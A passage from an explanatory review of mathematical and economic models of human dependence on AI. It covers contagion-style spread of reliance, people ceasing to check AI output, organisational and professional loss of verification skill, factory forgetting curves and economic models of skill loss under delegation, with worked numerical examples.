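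The square matters as much as the numbers, because losing the first tenth of the independent people removes 19% of their support. If support fell only in proportion to their number, dependence would rise smoothly from zero once the contact rate passed 1, and would fall back along the same path if the rate dropped. Solé and colleagues have no measurements that could show which case a real office resembles more. KopalniaWiedzy.pl's *Wielkie modele językowe jako wirus poznawczy* points out that their model is theoretical and gives no speed for any real change in society.

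It would also be hard to count the people in the third group. Solé told Primary that dependence begins when "removing the tool reveals a loss of a previously available cognitive capacity". By that definition, the two accountants who had never learned the finer points of fixed assets were not dependent, even though they could not do the work. He was also cautious about applying the definition to programming, navigation and translation, where tools may extend people's abilities. Excluding them would leave out some of the occupations in which AI use is easiest to record.

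### Wang's trap

Wang models the use of AI for advice and emotional support, dividing the population into casual users, dependent users and people who rely mainly on other people. A fourth variable, relational capital, represents the availability of good human support on a scale from 0 to 1. It grows when people turn to each other and shrinks when they turn to AI. In Wang's example, casual use reduces it half as much as dependence does.

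Low relational capital has two effects. People take up AI faster, and dependent users take longer to stop. Wang's example has these values, in unspecified units of time:

| | Relational capital intact | Relational capital gone |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate per existing user | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Average time as a casual user | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Share of casual users who become dependent | 69% | 69% |
| Average time as a dependent user | 2 | 20 |
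| Reproduction number | 0.85 | 13.4 |

The reproduction number is the adoption rate multiplied by the total time a new user spends influencing others. That time is 2.1 + 0.69 × 2, or about 3.5, with relational capital intact, and about 15.9 without it. Slower recovery therefore contributes more to the sixteenfold increase than faster adoption does.

A few AI users in a well-connected population soon go back to relying on people, because the reproduction number, 0.85, is below 1. After a large enough shock, however, the population settles with 48% of people dependent on AI, another 26% using it casually, and relational capital at 0.29. The unstable equilibrium between these two outcomes has only 9% dependent and 12% casual users, with relational capital at 0.83.

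Cutting the baseline adoption rate by a fifth would remove this trap, because it exists only while the reproduction number with relational capital intact is above about 0.69. However, Wang chose the parameter values for illustration, and with different values, removing the trap could take a much larger cut, or there could be no trap at all.

Links between groups can also cause dependence to spread. Wang simulates 30 groups in two communities. Each group alone has a reproduction number of 0.85, but exposure to AI users in other groups raises the whole network's to 1.13. A few users in one community are then enough for dependence to spread through the network.

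Relational capital, unlike skill, depends on what other people do. A person who never talks to a chatbot still loses out if her friends stop answering the phone. This makes Wang's feedback more plausible at the level of a whole population, but the evidence for it is thin. Wang cites a four-week randomised study in which heavier users of a chatbot were lonelier and socialised less, but the participants chose how heavily to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

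### What counts as transmission

According to *Scientists Say LLMs Appear to Be Acting as a Cognitive Virus* (Tangermann, 2026), Solé and colleagues write that the spread of language models has a "contagion-like component" because people learn from other people. This modest claim fits cases such as a programmer who sees a colleague finish early and asks how she did it.

A standard epidemic equation is a poor model of an employer's mandate to use AI. It makes new cases proportional to existing ones, so a mandate would have no effect in a company where nobody used AI yet. A product default is more like a contaminated well. When a software company switches on an assistant for all its customers, they are exposed on the same day, whether or not they know anyone who uses it. A price cut also reaches everybody at once.

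With these routes, dependence can persist even when the reproduction number is below 1. In the first example with a contact rate of 0.05, the reproduction number is 0.5, so an employer who calculated only that number would expect dependence to die out. But if the employer's policies also make 5% of the independent staff dependent each month, regardless of what their colleagues do, dependence settles at 41% of staff.

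Wang's equations also give casual and dependent users the same influence over others. This simplifies the model, but a skilled colleague who uses AI well may be much more likely to persuade others to use it than one who can't work without it.

### Recovery and immunity

People recover from most infections without trying, but recovering from dependence on AI means relearning skills, which takes effort and can produce poor work at first. Lambiotte's model includes this period, whereas in a compartmental model a person goes from dependent to independent instantly.

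The models can still show what faster recovery would do. In the two-group example, training that raised the unsupported recovery rate from 0.1 to 0.3 would help a dependent population escape more than it would protect an independent one. The contact rate above which the population tips into dependence would rise from 1 to 1.2, while the contact rate below which it escapes would rise from 0.6 to about 1.04.

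Immunity is a weaker analogy. Solé and colleagues propose "cognitive immunization", which KopalniaWiedzy.pl describes as checking the AI's answers, regularly doing tasks without it and using other sources of information. They find that this can limit dependence without making AI less popular. But these habits are more like regular exercise than a vaccine, because their protection lasts only as long as people keep them up.

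Models of adoption use "immune" in another sense, for people who won't adopt at all. *Service adoption spreading in online social networks* (2017) estimates that 73% of the users in Skype's network might not have been interested in the service it studied. At this value, the largest group of connected adopters in the model was the same size as the real one. The estimate doesn't show why those people didn't adopt, or whether a lower price or a new boss would have changed their minds.

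### Contagion or a common cause

When adoption spreads by contagion, the number of adopters follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) notes that a standard marketing model of how products spread is equivalent to a simple epidemic model. But an S-shaped curve isn't evidence of contagion, because it also appears when people don't influence each other and their adoption times follow a bell curve.

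The table compares two invented populations. In the first, each user recruits others at a rate of 0.3 a month and nobody stops using AI. In the second, the price of AI falls steadily, and each person adopts it when the price reaches the most they will pay. These maximum prices follow a bell curve, so adoption times do too, with an average of 20 months and a standard deviation of 5.7 months.

| Month | Adoption by contagion | Adoption by falling price |
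|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| 15 | 18.2% | 19.0% |
| 20 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 25 | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 96.0% |

No realistic survey could distinguish between the two, yet they need different policies. Raising the price would reverse the second but might have little effect on the first if people had come to like the tool.

Data on who is connected to whom are only limited evidence that AI use spreads from person to person. Colleagues often adopt at about the same time, but they also share a manager, a budget and deadlines, which could explain the timing. *Local cascades induced global contagion* (2016) mapped links between people who had adopted an online service and those who had adopted it before them. Such a link shows only that influence could have occurred. The study concluded that direct triggering by peers mattered locally, while outside triggers and later knock-on effects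 seemed to account for large-scale adoption.

An experiment could separate contagion from shared influences such as managers and prices. A company could give AI licences to randomly chosen employees and record whether their teammates then used AI more than employees whose teammates had received none. The shared influences would be the same on average for both groups, so a difference would be good evidence that AI use is contagious. To find out whether dependence spread too, the company would still have to test how well employees work without AI.

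### How COVID-19 forecasts fared

Epidemic modellers had an unusually good chance to test their methods during the COVID-19 pandemic, because they understood the basic mechanism and governments published new counts daily. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) summarises the results. Accuracy varied a lot between models, places and periods, and was worse for forecasts further ahead. Case forecasts missed the rapid rise at the start of the winter 2020 wave.

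Epidemic forecasts go wrong partly because a small error in the reproduction number compounds with each round of infection. Suppose each round takes five days and a modeller estimates the reproduction number at 1.2 when it is really 1.1. Her forecast of new cases will be about 1.3 times the true number after two weeks and more than 2.6 times the true number after eight weeks.

The reproduction number also changed, because people stayed at home when deaths rose and went out again when deaths fell. Rahmandad, Lim and Sterman built this response into a model of 92 countries in *Behavioral Dynamics of COVID-19* (2021). They found that reproduction numbers stayed near 1, even though deaths per person differed between countries by a factor of about a hundred. Differences in how strongly people responded to risk explained the differences in death rates.

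Suppose that the reproduction number would be 3 if nobody changed their behaviour, and that caution reduces it to 3/(1 + d/k), where d is daily deaths per million and k measures how much death people tolerate. Ignoring immunity, deaths level off when the reproduction number equals 1, which happens at d = 2k. A cautious country with k at 0.1 ends up with 0.2 daily deaths per million, and a tolerant one with k at 10 ends up with 20. Both have a reproduction number of exactly 1, so epidemiologists could not tell them apart by the number they watched most closely. *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R=1)* (2021) also concludes that the reproduction number settles at 1.

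Including behavioural responses seems to improve epidemic forecasts. An analysis of US death projections, cited in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, found better long-term accuracy in models that represented how transmission works and let behaviour respond within the model.

Still, adding behaviour makes a model harder to calibrate, because data from early in an outbreak may not show how people will respond later. In a 2024 review of COVID-19 models with behavioural responses, 68% of studies fitted their model to data, but only 25% compared its forecasts with what happened.

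### Reactions to dependence

Neither Wang's equations nor the two-group example accounts for people becoming warier of AI as dependence spreads. In the two-group example, a population with a contact rate of 0.7 could get stuck with 81% of people dependent. But if people notice the harm, so that the contact rate falls by 3% for every tenth of the population that becomes dependent, everybody eventually recovers, no matter how many people start out dependent.

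A fairly mild reaction can therefore determine whether lock-in occurs, but no one has measured how people react to skill loss around them. Some reactions would not help. *Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses* (2020) examines how people take more risks when contact becomes safer, and finds that this can reverse the intended effect of a safety measure under plausible conditions. Similarly, a company that advertised its AI as good for users' skills might lead them to use it more carelessly.

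People also have to see a harm before they can react to it. COVID-19 deaths were in the news every evening, but the accounting firm discovered that its accountants had lost skills only after it switched off the program, seven years after they had started to rely on it.

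## Models in which people stop checking AI output

People who check the AI's work can notice its errors, and sometimes their own declining skill, before either does much harm. Most models of the delegation loop leave out checking or assume that it declines along with skill. But in Biswas's simulation, nearly everyone can stop checking without losing any skill. Other work from 2026 examines organisations that delegate tasks they don't understand, and professions that stop training the people who could check. No model yet combines these problems, though it is fairly clear what one would have to include.

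### Accept, verify or work alone

Biswas simulates 400 people who each face 100 tasks in a row. For each task, a person can work alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. A correct answer scores 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0, minus a penalty for any effort. People usually pick the option that looks best, and the parameter θ sets how consistently they do so. At θ = 10, if one option looks 0.1 better than another, they are about 2.7 times as likely to pick the better-looking one.

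Each person judges the AI from a running tally of its correct, partly correct and wrong answers. The tally always records the true result of an answer she verifies, but unverified answers count for less and may be recorded as better than they were. The less she verifies, the less she knows about whether she should verify more. This lack of information has only a modest effect by itself. With a poor AI, average trust ends at 0.534 on a scale from 0 to 1 if people don't see what verification reveals, and at 0.497 if they do.

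Colleagues have a much larger effect. Each person sees what share of her contacts accepted AI answers unchecked on the previous task, and accepting becomes more attractive to her by s times that share. If s is 0.6 and half her contacts accepted, the increase is 0.3, almost a third of the difference in value between a correct answer and a wrong one. The increase doesn't depend on how good her contacts' answers were, whereas people in Lambiotte's model are slightly more likely to copy a peer who is doing well. On hard tasks with a poor AI, raising s from 0 to 0.6 cuts the share of tasks that people verify from 29% to 0.2%.

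### The tipping condition

Biswas also derives a simplified version in which everyone is identical and chooses between accepting and being careful. Let c be the advantage of care when there is no social pressure, and u the share of people who accept unchecked answers. The population is in equilibrium when

u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(su − c)))

Two stable equilibria can exist only if θs is above 4. Even then, c has to lie between two limits, given by

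c = su − (1/θ) ln(u/(1 − u)), where u = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4/(θs)))

With θ = 10 and s = 0.6, θs is 6, so the first condition holds. The two values of u are 0.21 and 0.79, which put the limits for c at about 0.26 and 0.34. If c is 0.3, the population ends up with either 7% or 93% of people accepting unchecked answers, depending on whether it starts below or above one half. If c is 0.2 or 0.4, the final share doesn't depend on the starting point.

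The full simulation showed no hysteresis. At every value of s, populations that started with low trust ended in the same state as those that started with high trust, even when Biswas raised θ to 30. Biswas attributes this to differences between people, chance, and changes in c as trust and task difficulty vary, all of which smooth the transition and keep the population outside the limits.

The reported figures suggest that the simulated population was never close to the conditions for a tipping point. Biswas measures overreliance as unchecked acceptance weighted by how wrong the answers are. This measure is 0.30 without social pressure and 0.52 when almost nobody checks, so people were probably accepting about 58% of answers unchecked before any social pressure began. In the simplified equation, that corresponds to c ≈ −0.03, meaning that checking was on average slightly less worthwhile than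 accepting. The equation then has only one solution, with 99.8% of people accepting unchecked answers at s = 0.6, much as in the simulation. A workplace where checking is clearly worthwhile might still have a tipping point. Where it is barely worthwhile, checking is more likely to fade gradually, which Biswas notes is harder to spot.

### Remedies that work through colleagues

Biswas tested three remedies on hard tasks, using a poor AI and setting s to 0.3. Regret is the value people lose by not making the best available choice.

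| Condition | Tasks verified | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 4% | 0.22 |
| Cost of checking cut by three quarters | 12% | 0.24 |
| Social pressure reduced to 60% of its strength | 17% | 0.20 |
| People also see who verifies | 100% | 0.07 |

The comparison unfairly favors the last remedy, because Biswas set the strength of visible verification to 1, more than three times that of visible acceptance. Weaker versions restored checking only partly. At a strength of 1, seeing everyone else verify is worth as much to a person as getting the answer right, so they might keep verifying even when it wastes time.

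Making AI output easier to check may also help people more than regret indicates. Regret measures how far their results fall short of the best available choice, and failing to check is a bigger mistake when checking takes little effort. Regret can therefore rise even while people's results improve.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) is much more favourable to easier checking. It predicts that sources, tests and other aids to verification reduce both missed errors and the total time spent, while a more accurate AI mainly saves time. The reasoning is easiest to follow with the error-detection formula that Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, describe as commonly used. A person who spends t minutes checking an item catches a share 1 − e^(−kt) of its errors, where k is how good she is at checking. Suppose that k is 0.2 and that a missed error costs as much as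 500 minutes of her time. She should stop checking when another minute would save less than a minute's worth of errors, which gives these results:

| AI error rate | Minutes of checking per item | Errors missed per 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.0 | 1 |
| 10% | 11.5 | 1 |
| 5% | 8.0 | 1 |
| 2% | 3.5 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 1 |

Each halving of the error rate saves her 3.5 minutes per item, but she misses as many errors as before. If better tools doubled k, she would miss half as many. At an error rate of 5%, she would then need only 5.8 minutes per item.

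Easier checking helps her so much because she has no colleagues to copy in this calculation. A company could find out which account fits its staff by giving some randomly chosen teams better checking tools and showing others how often their colleagues check AI output.

The calculation also assumes that k stays the same as the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors, so checking a very accurate AI thoroughly may take more effort than checking a less accurate one.

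### Delegating faster than understanding

*When Task Structure Is Ignored*, a paper from the 2026 System Dynamics Conference, models an organisation that delegates tasks to AI before it understands them. The organisation divides limited resources between enabling more delegation and understanding its tasks, which includes specifying them, measuring results and redesigning the work around AI. If delegation gets too far ahead of understanding, risk accumulates. After a delay, management responds by restricting AI use and centralising control. Requests to the central team then pile up, and the organisation learns less from using AI.

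For example, suppose a company delegates ten new tasks a month but comes to understand only six. Its managers will tolerate 20 poorly understood tasks, a number it reaches after five months, but they take another three months to react. By then there are 32. If they halt new delegation, the company needs a little over five months to catch up. If the restrictions also halve the speed at which it learns, it needs almost eleven. (These numbers are invented.)

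The model's simulations end in one of three ways: AI use grows safely, restrictions and backlogs stifle it, or the company gets stuck on a "delegation treadmill", with a lot of AI activity but little benefit. Putting more resources into understanding tasks makes safe growth more likely, especially when there is a lot of hype or managers tolerate little risk. Putting in too much slows useful delegation, so the benefits are often greatest at a moderate level.

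The clampdown is a late and crude balancing loop, and Biswas's model has no equivalent. The clampdown works only if managers notice the risk. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models people who estimate the risk of an AI failure from how often they have seen one. If they give each new month a weight of 10%, an initial estimate of 10% drops to 2.8% after a year without failures, even if their growing reliance has made a failure more likely. When a failure happens, people under pressure to produce may patch it with more AI.

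Anderson, Parker and Tan, in *Generative AI and Software Quality Dynamics*, model a more visible kind of accumulated risk, badly structured code that slows down later work. In their simulations, developers can sustain the benefits of AI if they spend well over the usual share of their time (under 20%) cleaning up this code. The model does not include the reviews that might have kept the bad code out.

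### A profession that runs short of checkers

An organisation that wants to check AI output properly can hire experts, as long as somebody has trained them. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, describes how a whole profession could run short:

1. AI does the work of entry-level staff, so firms hire fewer of them.
2. Those they do hire produce good work with AI, without the struggle that builds expertise.
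3. Fewer people in each generation develop deep knowledge of the field.
4. Fewer people can therefore tell when a plausible AI answer is wrong.
5. The risk of serious errors rises as AI use grows.
6. The risk stays hidden until a crisis, because people still catch the obvious errors.

The last step relies on a distinction between surface validation, such as noticing that a report is incoherent or badly formatted, and substantive validation, such as noticing that code which runs correctly will be very hard to maintain. Almost anyone can do the first, but the second takes expertise, such as a software engineer's grasp of architecture.

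Lovett compares expertise to a common pasture. A firm that cuts entry-level jobs keeps all the savings and can still hire experts trained by other firms, so the whole profession shares the loss. The loss also takes years to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, and each year 40 retire and are replaced by 40 people hired ten years earlier. If firms halve their hiring in 2023, the number of experts stays at 1,000 until 2033 and then falls by 20 a year. If firms notice in 2038, when 900 are left, and immediately restore hiring, the number still falls to 700 by 2048, when the new recruits start to become experts.

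The evidence covers only parts of this chain. Lovett cites US payroll data in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% in relative terms between October 2022 and September 2025. This supports the first step in some occupations, but the data don't measure anyone's ability to check AI output. Lovett also cites an experiment in which 80.7% of participants detected errors in an AI's recommendations, yet participants kept following its bad advice. Lovett interprets this to mean that participants lacked the deep knowledge that substantive validation requires. It could equally mean that people don't always act on errors they recognise, in which case more training in the subject might not help much.

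Lovett predicts the depletion of a profession rather than reporting it, and calls for models of the feedback loops and delays. One candidate is a balancing loop in which scarce experts become expensive and firms start training again. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic model on a similar idea. People gain expertise through the routine work that AI takes over, and the hours they have available limit how much AI output they can verify.

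### What an oversight stock would need

Besides the overseer's capability, Gaube and colleagues count the detectability of errors and the available time among the things that effective oversight depends on. A model could combine these with the detection formula from earlier:

errors missed = items × error rate × e^(−skill × minutes per item)

The table applies this to a reviewer with 100 hours a month. She starts with 600 items, an AI error rate of 5% and a checking skill of 0.2, all invented numbers. Each row adds a change to the row before it.

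| Change | Minutes per item | Errors caught | Errors missed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 86% | 4 |
| AI output doubles | 5 | 63% | 22 |
| Her skill halves | 5 | 39% | 36 |
| The AI's error rate halves | 5 | 39% | 18 |

By the end, she misses more than four times as many errors as at the start, even though the AI has become twice as accurate. Most of the early increase comes from lack of time, which a model based only on skill would leave out.

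The stock in this model is the reviewer's checking skill, which fades without practice and grows when she finds out what she got wrong, so the model also needs feedback on missed errors. If nobody discovers an error she missed, she learns nothing from it and her reviews look better than they are. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) takes this to an extreme by assuming that people learn only when the AI fails. With its settings, radiologists must stay engaged in 92% of the work to keep their skill constant if the AI fails 10% of the time, while software developers must stay engaged in only 75% if it fails 30% of the time. The assumption seems too strict, since a radiologist can also learn from a case that the AI got right. An employer can create feedback by planting known errors and telling reviewers which ones they missed.

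Biswas, *When Task Structure Is Ignored* and Lovett each cover only some of these requirements. Biswas includes the AI's error rate and the cost of checking, but treats each person's checking skill as fixed. Verifying always reveals the true result to the person, even though she can fail to detect a wrong answer. *When Task Structure Is Ignored* includes limited resources and a delayed reaction to risk, but it models an organisation's understanding of its tasks and leaves out how well or how long anyone checks each item. Lovett describes declining skill and hidden errors but quantifies neither.

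*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models people's checking ability as a stock that shrinks by a fraction each period and grows with practice and training. The modelled organisation also has an automated checker that sometimes stops working. With the weakest of three checkers, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the strongest, the organisation catches 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation no longer funds routine practice. Retraining begins at once and narrows the gap to six points within ten periods.

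Over the long run, the organisation with the strongest checker still misses fewer errors, 8.8% against 15.0%. Its choice is therefore reasonable unless errors during an outage are especially frequent or harmful. If they are, its reviewers need spare skill beforehand, because retraining doesn't help with errors that arrive before it takes effect. For example, if reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, they must start with about 1.37 (1/0.9³) times the minimum skill they need.

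Gan and Gan leave out how long each decision takes and people's tendency to defer to a working checker. The organisation in their model also foresees the loss of skill and accepts it to save money, whereas the accounting firm's managers didn't realise there was anything to lose.

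## Economic models of workers and firms that learn and forget

Like Gan and Gan, economists usually model people as weighing output today against ability later, whereas Huang and Vishnoi's programmer considers only which method works better at the moment. Two economic models from 2026 show that planning ahead greatly reduces the harm a worker does to herself, but doesn't protect her from an impatient manager or protect a community whose members each learn a little less. Both models need a rate at which knowledge fades, and economists' earlier estimates of such rates in factories differed widely.

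### Forgetting in shipyards and aircraft plants

American shipyards built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War. The hours needed per ship fell to about an eighth as the yards gained experience. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple examined whether the yards also lost some of what they had learned. They treated experience as a stock that grows with each ship built and shrinks by a fixed share every month. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* reports that their estimates of this share were between 15% and 25%.

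Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, applied the same idea to the Lockheed TriStar, an airliner that competed with the very similar DC-10. Lockheed gave him the labour hours for almost every one of the 250 planes it built between 1970 and 1984. Hours per plane fell to about a sixth of their starting level by the 112th plane and then rose again, which can't happen if a firm only learns. Leaving out some details, his equations are:

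- experience next month = r × experience this month + planes built this month
- hours per plane = A × experience^(−0.63)

Doubling experience cuts the hours needed per plane by about 35%. The best-fitting value of r, the share of experience kept each month, was 0.96, so Lockheed lost 4% of its experience a month. At two planes a month, experience would level off at 50 planes' worth, where the 4% lost each month equals the two planes added. If output then halved for several years, experience would drop towards 25 planes' worth and each plane would take about 55% more hours.

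Lockheed's production was erratic, ranging from four to 42 planes a year, which made the forgetting detectable. Military contractors usually build at a steady pace. Benkard notes that data from steady production might fit a learning rate of 20% with no forgetting about as well as a rate of 25% with some forgetting.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the shipyards using records from the National Archives. He allowed for changes in the mix of ships, tried other shapes for the learning curve and looked at labour turnover. He found much slower forgetting than earlier work had, at a rate that "may well be zero". *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes a summary that puts his estimate at 3% to 6% a month.

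| Estimate | Monthly loss | Experience left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, ships | 15–25% | 3–14% |
| Thompson, ships, as summarised later | 3–6% | 48–69% |
| Benkard, aircraft, ignoring differences between versions | 4.8% | 55% |
| Benkard, aircraft, allowing for them | 4.0% | 61% |

The two aircraft estimates show how omitting a cause can inflate the estimated decay rate. Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the TriStar while hours were already rising, and only about 70% of its existing experience carried over. A model that omits this setback counts the resulting extra hours as forgetting.

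For example, suppose a yard forgets nothing, pauses for six months and then builds a more complicated ship that takes 20% more hours. With the exponent of 0.63, a modeller who ignores the new design will conclude that the yard lost a quarter of its experience, or about 5% a month. An employer could make the same mistake when comparing how fast a team works without AI before and after a year of heavy AI use. The team may be slower because its members have forgotten things, the code has become more complicated or two of the best programmers have left.

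Estimates of learning have the same weakness. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) found that the estimated speed of learning changed when he included investment in equipment. He also found that some of the productivity gain came from a reduction in quality.

A firm's forgetting rate, even if correct, would not show how quickly one person forgets. When Lockheed laid people off, senior workers could move into the jobs of junior ones, and a single opening could set off as many as ten moves. The firm then had to retrain people who had forgotten nothing about their old jobs. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes later work by economists who had worked on costs at another aircraft maker. They examined whether labor hours rise during a slowdown on an assembly line because workers forget or because of other disruptions.

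### A worker who plans ahead

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model one worker and a decision-maker, who may be the worker herself or her manager. The decision-maker knows exactly how delegation will affect the worker's skill. Her output is

y = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

where S is her skill and u is the share of her work that she hands to AI. The equation has four parts:

- (1 − u)S is the work she does herself.
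- αu is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it. It is large when the AI fills in a standard report.
- βSu is the part of the AI's contribution that depends on her skill. It is large when a consultant has to know which questions to ask.
- γu² is subtracted because she delegates the easiest tasks first, so each further task gains her less.

Her skill follows the equation from the first worked example, with a rate κ in place of 0.1, so it settles at 1 − u if full skill is 1.

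The model is simplest when β = 1, because the AI then adds the same amount for a novice as for an expert and output reduces to S + αu − γu². Caosun and Aral illustrate this case with γ = 1, κ = 0.3 a year and a discount rate of 0.1, so output a year from now counts about 10% less than output today.

A unit of skill adds 1 to her yearly output at first. That advantage fades at 30% a year and she discounts it at 10% a year, so it is worth 1/(0.3 + 0.1), or 2.5, in total. Raising u by one unit would reduce her skill by 0.3 units a year, a loss worth 0.75. She therefore uses AI only if α is above 0.75, and the best share to delegate is (α − 0.75)/2.

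| α | Share delegated | Output at first | Skill eventually | Output eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.125 | 1.11 | 0.875 | 0.98 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1.50 | 0.375 | 1.42 | 0.625 | 1.05 |

With α at 1, she knowingly ends up less productive than if she had never used AI. The choice still benefits her overall, because her output stays above its old level for almost seven years and these early gains outweigh the later losses, leaving her discounted total 1.6% higher than without AI. At these settings, the eventual loss is never more than 1.6% of output, and it disappears once α passes 1.25.

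The loss depends heavily on the rate of forgetting. A κ of 0.3 gives skill a half-life of 2.3 years, about 17 times Krakauer's estimate for unused cognitive skills. At Krakauer's rate, the range of α in which she accepts an eventual loss shrinks from 0.75–1.25 to about 0.98–1.02. When skill fades within weeks, the loss comes almost as soon as the benefit, so she has little reason to accept it.

### An impatient manager

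A worker who decides for herself whether to use AI can't end up worse off overall, because she could have refused it. A manager who makes that choice for her and expects to leave in three years has less reason to care what she can do in ten. Caosun and Aral call it an "augmentation trap" when someone else's choice makes the worker's whole future worth less than it would have been without AI.

The next table keeps α at 1 and varies only how far ahead the decision-maker looks. The last column uses the worker's own discount rate of 10%.

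| Decision-maker | Share delegated | Output at first | Output eventually | Worker's total compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker who plans ahead | 12.5% | 1.11 | 0.98 | +1.6% |
| Manager with a three-year horizon | 26% | 1.19 | 0.93 | −0.3% |
| Manager with a one-year horizon | 38% | 1.24 | 0.85 | −5.2% |
| Anyone who ignores future skill | 50% | 1.25 | 0.75 | −12.5% |

The manager with the shortest horizon gets the best results in her first year, so a company that judges managers by annual output will tend to promote the wrong ones. But a manager has to be quite impatient to harm the worker. When β is 1, the worker loses overall only if the manager delegates more than twice as much as the worker would have chosen.

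In another example from Caosun and Aral, α is 0.8 and β is 1.3. A manager with a three-year horizon delegates 26% of the work, while a worker with a ten-year horizon would delegate 14%. Under the manager's choice, the worker's skill settles at 0.75 instead of 0.86. The worker still isn't in the trap, since solving the equations gives her a total discounted output about 0.7% higher than without AI.

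Her skill may also be worth something outside the job. A software engineer can use it to get a better offer in a city with many employers, but mostly can't in a company town. The firm ignores this value, so even a firm as patient as the worker delegates too much from her point of view. When α is 1, such a firm leaves her worse off if the value to her of each unit of skill outside the job is more than about a sixth of what it produces at work.

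One proposed remedy is to make part of a manager's bonus depend on what her former staff can do several years later, much as companies delay the payment of shares. Another is to redesign the work so that skill matters more, for instance by having junior lawyers draft their own analysis before they see the AI's. This redesign lowers output at first, so the managers who most need it are the least likely to adopt it.

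The theory would be fairly easy to test. A company could randomly give some managers annual bonuses and others multi-year ones, then regularly test their staff without AI. If Caosun and Aral are right, staff whose managers get annual bonuses should delegate more and lose more skill, but only where AI is useful enough to be worth using and not so useful that heavy delegation makes sense in the long run.

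### Does planning remove the tipping point?

When β = 1, everyone ends up at the same skill level, whatever their starting skill. The two end states in Huang and Vishnoi's model do not arise here, partly because the AI is equally useful to everyone and partly because the worker considers what she will lose.

When β is above 1, more skilled people delegate more. An expert who delegates heavily loses skill, finds the AI less useful and goes back to doing more of the work herself, so the loop is balancing. Caosun and Aral cite evidence that experienced developers accept more suggestions from AI agents than beginners do, but fewer from tools that complete a line of code. The same programmer could therefore be in a balancing loop with one tool and a reinforcing loop with another.

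The loop is reinforcing when β is below 1, and Caosun and Aral report that workers can then split permanently into experts and people with no skill. In their example, full skill is 5, and workers who start below about 1.67 lose all their skill. However, their equations give 1.67 only if the decision-maker gives no weight to future skill. At their stated discount rate, a novice with skill 1 would produce a discounted total of 30 if they never used AI and 16.5 if they delegated everything. Nobody who planned ahead at that rate would choose to lose all their skill, but a sufficiently impatient manager might still have them delegate everything.

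Foresight can therefore greatly weaken the individual loop when people have it, but the accounting firm's managers did not. In the table above, full information cuts delegation from 50% to 12.5%. Caosun and Aral argue that raising awareness won't prevent skill loss, and it is true that a fully informed person still accepts some.

### Knowledge that other people use

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study a loss of knowledge that individual foresight can't prevent. They distinguish between general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor needs both, and in the model, knowing the patient's symptoms has no value to a doctor who knows nothing about the disease.

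People who solve a problem of their own often learn something that others could use too. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system and also learns something that could save other programmers a week. Nearly all of her reward comes from the repair, so she decides how much effort to put in on that basis. Economists call the benefit to other programmers an externality, an effect on people who have no part in the decision.

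AI then offers advice about her particular case. She needs to make less effort to get her own system working, so she contributes less to what everybody knows. Meanwhile, general knowledge goes out of date as new diseases, products and technologies appear. In each period of the model:

1. People see the current stock of general knowledge and choose how much effort to put into learning.
2. They combine what they learn about their own case with the AI's advice and make a decision.
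3. The community pools the general part of what they learned.
4. The world changes a little, which makes some of the pooled knowledge obsolete.

More general knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, because understanding a particular case is more useful to someone who understands the subject. The stock of general knowledge therefore has its own reinforcing loop, because less knowledge reduces effort, which reduces knowledge further. More accurate AI advice also makes effort less worthwhile.

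### Why more accurate AI can make people worse off

The next table solves the model for one set of invented values. A decision succeeds only if the person gets both the general part and the context-specific part right. AI accuracy is the amount of information in the AI's advice, as a multiple of what people know about their own case before they make any effort. (Effort e costs e²/2, the community has size 10, the variance of the general unknown grows by 0.1 each period, and the remaining settings are 1.)

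| AI accuracy | Effort compared with no AI | General part right | Context-specific part right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94% | 72% | 68% |
| 2 | 22% | 82% | 92% | 76% |
| 4 | 5% | 67% | 97% | 65% |
| 6 | 1% | 51% | 99% | 50% |

Moderately accurate AI improves decisions, because people gain more in judging their own case than they lose in general knowledge. As accuracy rises further, they have little left to gain in judging their own case, while general knowledge keeps falling and each further loss does more damage. At an accuracy of 4, people make worse decisions than they would without AI.

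Everyone in the table is acting sensibly. Given the general knowledge they inherit, people in every generation do better with the AI than without it. They would do better still if everyone made more effort, but one person's extra effort makes no noticeable difference to the total.

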